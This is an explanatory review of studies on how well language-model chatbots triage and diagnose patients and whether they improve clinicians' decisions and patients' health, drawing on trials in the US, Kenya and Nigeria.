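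Doctors rely heavily on the questions they ask patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. Microsoft's simulated cases showed that models can choose useful questions, but another model answered them in clinical language.

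*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial that compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom app that leads the user through a series of questions. Participants judged how urgent a case was, then judged it again after using one of the tools. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Most of Ada's benefit came from cases that people could safely treat at home. Detection of emergencies rose with both tools, but not significantly.

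This supports the view that a tool should lead the questioning, but Ada and ChatGPT differ in many other ways. Even with Ada's good questions, participants who were wrong at first and got correct advice from it switched to the right answer only 37% of the time.

Google has tested models that ask more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a version that sought context before answering their own health questions. The study measured what users thought of the answers, not whether the answers were right. Google later had an AI system take medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that no conversation met the safety criteria, set in advance, for a supervising physician to end it, although physicians stepped in with corrections or additions in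 up to six. All the patients used the system, so the study can't show whether they were better off for it.

### Tests of triage advice in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

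In cases that clearly called for the emergency department, 33 of the chatbot's 64 answers (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. In cases suitable for home care, 65% of its answers were too cautious, although none recommended the emergency department. Its advice in borderline cases changed more often when relatives or friends played down the symptoms, but nearly always stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable.

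The 52% comes from only four written cases, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. One case in each pair included test results. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 answers. The 52% is therefore evidence of a serious weakness in particular cases, but it doesn't estimate the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss.

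The chatbot's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was also unreliable. It appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the case gave only symptoms and in none when the case included normal laboratory results, which don't change the risk of suicide.

OpenAI objected to the test's format. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the chatbot is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, but the researchers instructed it to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

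Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much the format matters. They gave the original 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording of the cases (original or in a patient's own style) and the form of the answer (a choice of letters or free text). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted all the free-text answers, including their own, to the four-level scale.

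| Wording | Answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The format barely changed overall accuracy, but it tripled the share of emergencies rated too low. In many of the free answers counted as errors, the model still advised the patient to be seen the same day. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. Across all the cases, 60% of free answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not yet have.

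Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't clear it. It scored 80.0% on the same basic versions of the cases, close to the other models' scores, and rated one of the four emergencies too low. The 52% figure also includes the other versions, which the replication didn't run. Doctors also disagree about the cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating these patients, while the clinician who checked the replication did not accept that the asthma patients had to go to an emergency department.

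Newer chatbots still make some of these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 answers about high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

### Reasoning, questioning or deployment

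In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the Oxford study, said that AI "has the medical knowledge" but people struggle to get useful advice from it. On this view, the gap in naming conditions is only weak evidence against the models' reasoning. If reasoning means drawing correct conclusions from given information, missing gallstones isn't a failure of reasoning when the user hasn't told the model where the pain is.

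A doctor who didn't ask where the pain was would be blamed, because asking is part of the job. Anyone who counts such questions as part of clinical reasoning will see a model's failure to ask them as a reasoning failure. The transcripts support that criticism for some conversations, such as the one about the headache. They don't support it for the larger loss, which came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models could have reduced that loss by explaining which possibility was most likely or most dangerous, but this is a communication skill.

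The models' own judgment is more clearly at fault on urgency. Given the full scenario, they chose the right place of care only 56.3% of the time, so about 44% of the choices would have been wrong even with perfect communication. The 2026 models did better on a different set of cases, and some of their remaining errors may reflect disagreement between doctors.

Developers attribute much of the poor performance to old models and artificial tests. There is some evidence that the way a model is deployed affects its results. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, higher than any model in the four main formats, though they ran this test only once. OpenAI argues that models work better in real conversations, but only evidence from real conversations could show this. In the Oxford study, people could send as many messages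 as they liked, and the results were still worse than when the models received the whole case at once. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which models can ask questions and receive scripted answers. That would measure how well newer models gather information, but not whether people follow their advice.

Whether the chatbots help also depends on what they are compared with. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use these tools because the advice is "substantially better than nothing". The control group in the Oxford experiment had other sources of advice, since they could search the internet and read the health service's website. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Wachter, but it gives people with good alternatives little reason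 to prefer the chatbots of 2024.

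## Whether the models improve care when clinicians use them

Clinicians should benefit more from a language model than the public, because they know which symptoms matter and can recognise a bad suggestion. They do slightly better on written cases, on average, with a model's help. Expert reviewers preferred the notes and treatment plans that clinicians at Kenyan clinics wrote with a model's help, but a trial there with more than 9,000 patients found no clear improvement in the patients' health.

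### Accuracy on written cases

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to diagnose as many as they could of six unpublished written cases, which researchers later also gave to o1. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, and all of them could use ordinary resources such as Google. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

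The 92% is uncertain because it comes from three attempts at each of the six cases. GPT-4's true lead over the doctors who worked without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The scoring also favoured thorough writing. Each answer had to give three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, and those findings could earn up to 12 points, compared with two for the final diagnosis.

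GPT-4 might have helped the doctors more if they had known how to use it. The researchers refined the prompt for the tests of GPT-4 alone, while the doctors had to write their own, and nine of the 25 with access had used it at most once before. Doctors who used it more than once a month seemed to gain about 5 points, but the confidence interval runs from −7 to 16. The doctors may also have stuck to their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial tested neither explanation.

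A later trial by Goh's team, first released as *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, found a clearer gain. It gave 92 doctors five cases about treatment decisions, which researchers also used to test o1. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Doctors using it took about two minutes longer per case. In a third trial, by McDuff and colleagues (2025), 20 internists worked on case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with a specially trained Google model.

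The table uses results collected in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. The last column shows how much of the model's lead over unaided doctors they made up by using it.

| Task | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Five treatment cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
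| 302 journal cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

Doctors using the model did not outscore the model alone in any of these trials. They nearly matched it on the treatment cases, where GPT-4 had led unaided doctors by only eight points. On the diagnostic cases, where the models had larger leads, using the model closed half of the gap or less.

A tool designed for doctors doesn't necessarily do better. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 physicians from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. One group used Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system, and the other used conventional search tools. The doctors' first choice was right in 22.2% of cases before using the AI system and 33.3% after, compared with 23.3% before using search and 35.0% after. The AI group took 94 seconds per case, and the search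 group took 206. Yesil Science warns that the tool merely speeds up mistakes, and the researchers saw signs of overconfidence and over-reliance. But similar accuracy in less than half the time is a benefit if doctors can spend the time they save on patients.

Small trials can easily miss a modest improvement. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 42 studies in which access to a model raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by an average of 0.22 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with a model scores higher than about 59% of doctors without one.

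The average effect in the meta-analysis equals about 3.6 points on the scale of Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, given the standard deviation of 16.2 points they assumed when planning it. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Its confidence interval includes both 3.6 and zero, so the result is compatible with a small benefit or with none. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis were preprints or took place in simulated settings, so the average may not hold in a busy clinic.

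### Expert ratings of decisions in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' work during a visit, though the clinicians still make every decision. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the record so far. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

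*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits, or 5.5 per 100. These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool.

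The difference between the groups grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use AI Consult. Clinicians had used an earlier version, which gave advice only when they clicked a button, in only about 60% of visits. These findings suggest that training and workflow design matter, but Penda was also improving the tool during the first part of the study, so the effect of encouragement is hard to isolate. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper, which made an independent test more important.

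In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. A panel of family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

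These ratings measure what clinicians wrote, which may differ from the care they gave. AI Consult let them copy its suggestions into the record, so a note could improve even if the care stayed much the same. The trial's more specific measures of care showed little change. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no clear difference in how often clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. Several of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

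The tool may have saved some money. Adjusted spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost about 4 cents. These figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Reviewers and examining physicians in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of notes with the judgement of physicians who had examined the same patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then separately examined and treated the patient before rating the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

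The health workers thought the feedback improved care in 95% of visits. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. But the physicians found a treatment error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans were 2.5 percentage points less likely to leave out a medicine the patient needed, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless, about 10 per 100 patients compared with 8 before.

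Academic physicians then reviewed the notes of 59 patients. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients mainly because the examining physicians had judged a plan especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. After the feedback, the share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points according to the academics but by only 4 points according to the examining physicians, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. The academics also clearly favoured the revised plans when asked which would do less harm, while the examining physicians did not.

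Such a gap could arise whenever reviewers judge a plan by the findings in a note. If the health worker never asked about an important symptom, a plan that overlooks it can still look sensible. A physician who has examined the patient is more likely to know what is missing. But this can't fully explain the gap in Nigeria, because the academics could also read the examining physician's notes and the test results.

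Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model seems to have prompted health workers to address the condition, even though its instructions described it as a low priority. The academics gave the revised plans more credit for this than the examining physicians did. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians, who had met the patients, may have thought the extra treatment wouldn't work or wasn't what the patient had come for.

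Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. After the feedback, health workers ordered anaemia tests for 23 more patients without anaemia but only one more with it, leaving 44 of the 49 anaemic patients untested. The feedback prevented some unnecessary malaria tests but didn't significantly improve the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary tract infections. The examining physicians failed to order tests for 45 of the 49 anaemic patients, so their judgement is an imperfect standard too.

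### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google tested its conversational system AMIE by having it take histories from 98 real patients. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient's clinician received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians used the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses.

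AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Reviewers who did not know which answers were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The comparison probably makes AMIE look better than it is. The clinicians could read its suggestions before making their own diagnoses, so the two sets of answers were not independent. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often came from the same clinician. If AMIE's suggestion influenced that clinician, the researchers could have been judging AMIE against its own suggestion. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these 52 patients, though its accuracy was still high for the 46 whose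 diagnosis a test had confirmed.

Without a comparison group, the study also can't show whether AMIE improved the clinicians' decisions. Clinicians who had read the transcript gave 44 survey responses. In 57% of these, they reported that the transcript had definitely or probably changed what they did, and in 75% that they found it helpful.

### What clinicians do with the advice

Much of a model's advantage on written cases disappears when clinicians have to decide what to do with its advice. In the Kenyan trial, the expert panel judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it examined. The clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' responses to the advice justified only 28.4% of the time.

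Those figures suggest that the Kenyan clinicians ignored a lot of good advice, though some may have had good reasons that they never wrote down. The panel based its judgement on written records, and in Nigeria the physicians who had met the patients were less impressed with the model's contribution than the academics who read the notes.

The Nigerian study also shows why following more of the advice would not necessarily help. On average, the model suggested 3.8 changes to the health worker's plan per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each change would bring the plan closer to the examining physician's. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The health workers adopted 37% of the changes that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved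 them further away, so they barely distinguished between the two.

Incomplete notes explain only a small part of this. When Abaluck and colleagues regenerated the feedback from the physician's description of the patient, the advice on laboratory tests improved, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plans further apart.

Busy clinicians may also stop looking at the advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a system that uses several language models to advise emergency department doctors. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled suggestions appropriate, but the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If that rate held throughout a shift, a doctor with a 50% chance of using it at the start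 would have about a 12% chance six hours later.

Yesil blames workload and tiredness. These could explain the decline within each shift, but they could not explain the fall over four weeks by themselves, since doctors presumably started each shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have found that they rarely learned anything new from the advice.

### Patients' health in the Kenyan trial

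Agweyu and colleagues' main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (0.55 to 1.08).

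The raw percentages lean slightly against the tool, while the adjusted odds lean in its favour. This can happen when one group has more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, as in this invented example:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3%) | 40 in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1%) |
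| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics. It looks harmful in the totals only because most patients in its group went to Clinic A, where failures are more common anyway. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real trial had similar imbalances because Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, the group with the tool had 1,088 patients and the group without it had 401, while at Pipeline they had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw and adjusted results differ, but this uneven spread is a likely reason. Differences between individual clinicians may also have contributed.

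The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted figure came from the planned analysis and is the better guide, but its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. In the earlier Kenyan study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not significant either.

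In the SHAKED study, the average stay was 4.9 hours both in the unit with the system and in the unit without it. The study recorded no adverse events. Length of stay measures how quickly a department works and is weak evidence of whether its patients recover.

### Why rare outcomes require very large trials

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The number of patients required in each group is roughly

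*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less new information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number by 1.5. The table applies the same method to smaller effects and rarer outcomes, before allowing for patients who drop out.

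| Outcome | Fall to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | From 2% to 1% | About 7,000 |
| Treatment failure | From 2% to 1.6% | About 52,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death | From 0.4% to 0.3% | About 164,000 |

Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the difference is squared in the formula. In the actual trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it after simulations suggested that detecting a modest reduction in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

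Their best estimate is that the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But the tool costs only about four cents per patient to run, so it would be well worth the money if the effect is real.

The benefit shrinks again when measured by patients' health instead of clinicians' decisions, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If AI Consult prevented treatment errors in seven visits out of 100, about the rate in the 2025 study, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent 0.35 failures per 100 visits. That would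 lower a 2% failure rate to 1.65%, a change probably too small for a trial of 9,000 patients to detect.

Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Fourteen days may be too short for some improvements to appear, such as better control of a chronic disease. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, which left less room for the tool to help. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could have shared what they learned.

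A small effect on patients' health is weak evidence that a model can't reason, because its advice may be sound even if a clinician ignores it or the patient would have recovered anyway. For the same reasons, a high score on written cases is a poor guide to how much a clinic's patients will benefit.

Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4o, but Penda found that speed mattered more than a reasoning model's extra ability, because clinicians are reluctant to change a plan they have already explained to the patient. Even with much better advice, the effect on health would be hard to measure in ordinary primary care. It should be easier to measure in hospitals, where a wrong decision is more likely to cause serious harm.
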